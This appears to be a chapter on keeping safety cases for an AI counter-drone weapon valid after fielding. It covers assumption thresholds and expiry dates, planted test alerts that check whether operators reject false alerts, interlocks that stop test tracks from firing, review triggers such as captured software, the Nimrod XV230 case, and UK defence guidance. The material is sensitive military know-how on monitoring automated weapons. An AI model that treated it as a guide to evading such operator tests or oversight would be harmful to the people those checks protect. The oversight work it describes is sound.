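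A row can also turn out never to have been true. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, distinguishes changes in the facts from changes in what people know. The enemy's new drone is a change in the facts, whereas an operator who discovers that the software has always labelled a certain kind of kite hostile has learned something that was already true. Kwik notes that most rules for repeating a legal review of a weapon apply when somebody modifies it, so such a discovery would not trigger them.

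### What each assumption needs

Each assumption needs a measured indicator, a threshold, an expiry date, an owner, and a person with authority to restrict or withdraw the system. The expiry date is needed because a threshold catches only bad results, not missing ones. If the training officer falls ill and nobody tests the operators, no result will cross the threshold, so the assumption has to lapse automatically. In their review of 240 testing practices, Richard and colleagues also recommend expiry conditions and named owners, but they don't specify how large a change should trigger action.

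| Assumption | Sign and threshold | Expires | Owner | Who can restrict or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each operator rejects at least 80% of false alerts | She accepts 6 or more of 50 planted alerts | 4 weeks after her last full test | Training officer | Duty officer on shift |
| At most one in ten drones is of a type, or flew a route, absent from the trial | 2 or more such drones in a week | 3 weeks after the last complete count | Intelligence officer | Airfield commander |
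| An operator approves every engagement | 1 engagement without a recorded approval | When a new commander arrives, or after 6 months | Airfield commander | Operational headquarters |

In the first row, the duty officer has the authority because the commander may be asleep or away during a night shift. In the last row, the commander gains time by relaxing the rule, so somebody above him needs the power to intervene.

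Restricting the system is often safer than withdrawing it. Suppose a check shows that the airfield is on course for 73 wrongful engagements a year. Switching the system off for two weeks would prevent about three of them, but about eight hostile drones would arrive in that time. Bringing back an independent second approver would cut the yearly number of wrongful engagements to about seven and keep the system running. The scope statement should state in advance which restriction follows each check result. Withdrawal makes more sense when nobody knows the cause of a fault, or when the fault could send an interceptor towards a crewed aircraft.

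### Fifty planted alerts

The airfield's system produces about three false alerts a month. If the rate at which operators reject them falls from 95 to 80 per cent, there is a 51 per cent chance (0.8³) that they reject all three, so a month without mistakes is weak evidence that the rate has held. Fifty false alerts would take more than 16 months to occur naturally, and each of four operators would need more than five years to see 50.

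The training officer can plant them instead. Every four weeks, each operator receives 50 test alerts in which the software recommends engaging something harmless, such as a bird or a friendly helicopter. If she accepts each one with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that she accepts six or more is

1 − Σ C(50, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁵⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to 5,

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k alerts from 50. The table compares this threshold with two others.

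| Act if she accepts | Chance of a needless alarm, if she still rejects 95% | Chance of catching a fall to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 10% | 98% |
| 6 or more | 4% | 95% |
| 8 or more | 0.3% | 81% |

Six is a reasonable compromise. If four operators each take 13 tests a year, it leads to about two needless alarms annually. After a failed test, a second person could approve that operator's engagements while she takes a second test of 50 cases. An operator who still rejects 95 per cent would fail both tests about once in 700 times, while one whose rate has fallen to 80 per cent would fail both about 91 per cent of the time.

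The count doesn't show whether an operator has stopped looking or lost the skill to recognise a bird, and the two need different remedies. A drop in her rejection rate below the limit could also go unnoticed until the next test. Until then, the weekly record of time spent on the camera picture has to serve as the check.

### What planted alerts do to trust

Planted alerts change the behaviour they measure. In four weeks, each operator sees only about four alerts for hostile drones and fewer than one natural false alert. After the training officer adds 50 harmless alerts per operator, about 93 per cent of the alerts each operator sees are harmless. An operator could learn to reject nearly everything, pass every test, and then reject the alert for a real attack.

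Planting 50 hostile drones as well would reveal that habit, because she would fail those tests. It would also measure how many correct recommendations she rejects. Over 20 shifts in four weeks, this comes to five tests a shift. About half of her alerts would then be harmless, compared with 15 per cent in normal service, so she would probably still be more suspicious than usual. To check for this, the training officer could occasionally plant very few alerts for a week and see whether she spends less time on the camera picture.

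Operators should know that the tests exist and learn the result soon after each decision. This gives them the outside reports that weaken the operator loop. The good results may then depend on continued testing, so the scope statement should list the tests as a condition of use. In JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence calls for training with edge cases that stress the operator and the AI, so that users can calibrate their trust. Planted alerts would extend that training into service.

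### Keeping a test from causing an engagement

An operator will accept some planted alerts, and her approval must not fire anything. Two independent blocks are safer than one. First, the test software can attach a hidden mark to each planted track, and the jammer and interceptor launcher can reject any command that carries it. Second, the launcher can require the radar to confirm, through a separate connection, that an object is at the track's position. The second block works only if testers place planted tracks in empty sky and never attach a false label to a real bird or aircraft.

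Some further rules follow from the airfield's other loops:

- The software removes all planted tracks when a real hostile track appears.
- Nobody plants alerts in automatic mode, because no operator stands between the alert and the launcher.
- Planted tracks stay out of the engagement log, or the contractor will retrain the software on drones that never existed.
- They also stay off the displays at air traffic control and headquarters, where someone could take them for an attack from across the border.

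Another danger, which engineering can't remove, is that an operator who is unsure about a track may approve it because she thinks it is probably a test. If it is the air ambulance, neither block will stop the interceptor. Her instructions should therefore be to treat every alert as real, and the training officer should ask her why she made each wrong approval.

### Events that should trigger a review

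Counting works for operators because the training officer can repeat the test. It works less well for the enemy, because only about four hostile drones appear each week. If the share of unfamiliar drones rises from 10 to 30 per cent, the chance of seeing two or more unfamiliar ones in a given week is about 35 per cent. Countermeasure cycles last a few weeks, so the count may not confirm a change until the enemy has moved on to the next one.

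A crisis gives even less warning, because the first clear sign that the neighbour has misread the jamming could be artillery fire. The safety case therefore needs review triggers that occur before the harm.

| Event | What becomes doubtful | First response |
|---|---|---|
| The enemy captures an interceptor or a copy of the software | The decoy tests, because the enemy can now search for weaknesses in private | The contractor's red team studies the same parts that the enemy has |
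| Another unit reports a new countermeasure | The false-alert limits, which cover only listed objects and decoys | The contractor adds it to the tests, and a second person approves similar tracks |
| A rival fields drones that need no radio link | The value of jamming and of the radio receiver | The commander reviews when to use interceptors |
| Either government raises its alert level | The acceptance of the crisis risk, which assumed calmer conditions | Headquarters approves any jamming near the border |

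American policy already has a trigger of this kind. As Kwik notes, a variant of an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review under Directive 3000.09 if the expected countermeasures differ substantially from those in the original approval. The clause applies to variants, however, so it would not require a review if the airfield's unmodified system faced a new countermeasure.

### The Nimrod safety case

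On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. In a later speech, Haddon-Cave (2017), who led the official review, attributed the accident to fuel leaking onto hot pipes.

The defence company BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team drew up a safety case for the Nimrod, with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. Further extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* show that the work cost more than £400,000 and ran from April 2001 to March 2005 (about 18 months before the fire).

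Haddon-Cave's review, published in October 2009, called this safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". It was full of errors and missed the key dangers. Those involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so writing the case became a paperwork exercise. The review, as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Nobody can prove what a better case would have achieved, but the danger could have been found. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists design flaws dating from 1969, 1979 and 1989, and earlier incidents that should have served as a warning.

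A long record is weaker evidence than it sounds. By the calculation used for the clean tracks, 30 years without a fatal fire would rule out only a rate above about one every ten years. The design changed in 1989, so the earlier years were a record of a different design. The 16 years from then until 2005 would rule out only a rate above about one every five years.

The Nimrod's flaws were older than its safety case, so it is not an example of a sound case that expired. It is better evidence that authors need to look for reasons their claims could be false, and that having an independent adviser does not guarantee that anyone will. In December 2009 the Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, told MPs how the government would respond. The UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) lists a new military aviation authority and changes to how airworthiness is managed and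 to the Ministry's relationship with industry.

### What British guidance requires after fielding

Under the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), project teams should keep trying to refute the safety case throughout the system's life. If they find evidence against an accepted argument, they should question the whole case and may have to take the system out of service. Reasons to revise the case include a new role for the system and changes in its operating environment or safety management. Teams can also keep a separate list of data and assumptions, which would be a good place for the thresholds and expiry dates above.

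The guidance gives no thresholds. Under both the guidance and JSP 936, each project decides how often to check. JSP 936 requires assurance of how the AI behaves when an adversary pushes it outside its operating envelope, including whether it should shut down safely or keep working. But the Ministry of Defence calls JSP 936 an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools are still in development.

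Several people and organisations can stop or restrict a system. The Defence Safety Authority can remove its operating approvals. If the safety case concludes that the system is not safe enough, the Duty Holder, usually a senior person in the command that uses it, decides whether to use it anyway. Risks that remain unacceptable after every practicable safeguard go to officers or officials at two-star level, equivalent to a major general. Any agreement to accept them must be in writing and state the circumstances, such as overriding military necessity.

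The Ministry of Defence has also appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer in each of 17 defence organisations. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the Ministry's report, summarises their annual statements. These officers check that their organisation has suitable processes and routes for raising concerns, but are not responsible for assuring individual systems. An officer could therefore give an accurate annual statement while the airfield's operator assumption was months out of date.

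The Ministry says its work on responsible AI is at a "formative stage", and its biggest difficulty is a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced staff. It manages risks at the lowest appropriate level, but novel, higher-risk or contentious uses may need approval from ministers. The report gives no figures for systems reviewed, restricted or withdrawn. It is good evidence that the Ministry is building a review structure, but not that the structure catches false assumptions.

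### Iterative assessment

Kwik proposes a more continuous process. Legal approval of a military AI system would always be provisional, and reviewers would collect data from operations instead of waiting for complaints. Commanders would share reports of errors with each other and with their superiors, and restrict the system without waiting for the formal review.

In one of Kwik's hypothetical cases, drones mistake civilians for targets because of a pattern in local clothing that is visible only from a certain angle. Several platoons each see an error and dismiss it as an isolated accident. Ten airfields that use the same counter-drone system could miss a shared fault in the same way. If the expected rate is 0.2 wrongful engagements of a certain kind per airfield per month, each airfield has an 18 per cent chance of at least one in a month, so a single case is weak evidence of a fault. But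 six or more in a month across all ten airfields, where two are expected, would happen by chance less than 2 per cent of the time.

Kwik thinks commanders should respond to the broadest plausible explanation until they know the cause. In the clothing case, a commander could stop using the drones, or use them only where no local civilians are present. Continuing to fly them whenever nobody in view wears distinctive clothes would be unreasonable, because at that stage the clothing is only a guess at the cause. After several wrongful engagements near the ambulance's route, the airfield's duty officer could apply the same rule by restricting interceptors along the whole route, not just for one type of helicopter.

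Tracking civilian harm after every attack, as Kwik proposes, takes people and surveillance aircraft away from other work, and he presents the process as best practice, not as binding law. His cases are hypothetical, so they show how sharing reports could help but not how many errors it would prevent. Provisional approval is also open to the ethical objection that civilians may die before anyone discovers the flaw. Kwik accepts that initial accidents may be unavoidable and aims to prevent their repetition. That is a reason to monitor a system after it has passed demanding tests, but it doesn't justify making the tests less demanding.

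### A reviewer's checklist

These questions are meant to find hidden exclusions, which are feedback loops that the safety case doesn't cover and that nobody has openly excluded.

| Question | Answer that suggests a hidden exclusion |
|---|---|
| Where does each loop in the register appear in the scope statement? | "That one is outside our contract" |
| Who would notice if this assumption became false, and how soon? | Nobody, or only after the safety margin has gone |
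| Does the warning sign come from outside the system's own log? | The system is checking its own record |
| How often would this monitor miss the change it looks for? | Nobody has calculated it |
| Where is the other safety case that covers this loop? | It is still a draft, or states a different condition |
| What is the total harm if every figure reaches its limit at once? | The author has only tested each limit separately |
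| What has changed since the date of the evidence? | "Nothing", although the software, staff or enemy has changed |
| Who can restrict the system tonight, and have they practised it? | A committee that meets once a quarter |
| What evidence against the claim did the team look for? | The file contains only successful tests |
| Which assumptions has somebody renewed without new evidence? | All of them, on the same day |

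The reviewer should ask to see the evidence behind each answer, and should speak to an operator as well as the author. If the author says that two people approve each engagement at night, an operator who worked last night's shift can say whether two people approved each one.

### Secrecy and wartime urgency

Independent reviewers can check only what they are allowed to see. The Ministry of Defence says unclassified safety documents should generally be available to other departments, safety regulators and authorised public representatives. The airfield's results for decoys and jamming would probably be classified, so outsiders would see less of the evidence on the adversary loop than on any other. The Ministry's AI ethics panel includes critics from outside government and has looked at real cases, but it advises and does not approve individual systems.

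Some of this secrecy is justified, because an enemy who knew which decoys the contractor had tested would try others. The Ministry could still publish a list of which loops a safety case claims, assumes, assigns or leaves out, and let a reviewer with security clearance check the numbers. Even that list could reveal a weakness, so some scope statements will have to stay entirely secret.

Secrecy can also stop a monitor from working inside the project. An intelligence officer may know that the enemy has captured an interceptor but be unable to reveal the source. She can still tell the contractor that the decoy tests are out of date as of today. The scope statement should name someone at the contractor who is cleared to receive that message.

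In wartime, a reviewer may get two days instead of two months. It then makes sense to start with the loops that could cause the most harm, which at the airfield are the crisis loop and deception in automatic mode, and to mark the rest as unreviewed. Commanders may also have to use a system before anyone finishes checking it, because drones are already approaching. The Ministry's procedure allows for this. A safety case is still valid if its conclusion is that the system is not safe enough, and the Duty Holder then decides whether to use it.

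The reviewer then has to keep that conclusion intact. If a commander needs the system for the next 30 days, the file should record his reasons, the restrictions and the date his permission ends. Under the same procedure, a manager who overrules independent advice must justify the decision with evidence, and advice that managers keep rejecting goes to more senior people. The reviewer should also attach a list of the documents the project withheld, so the next reviewer knows where to start.
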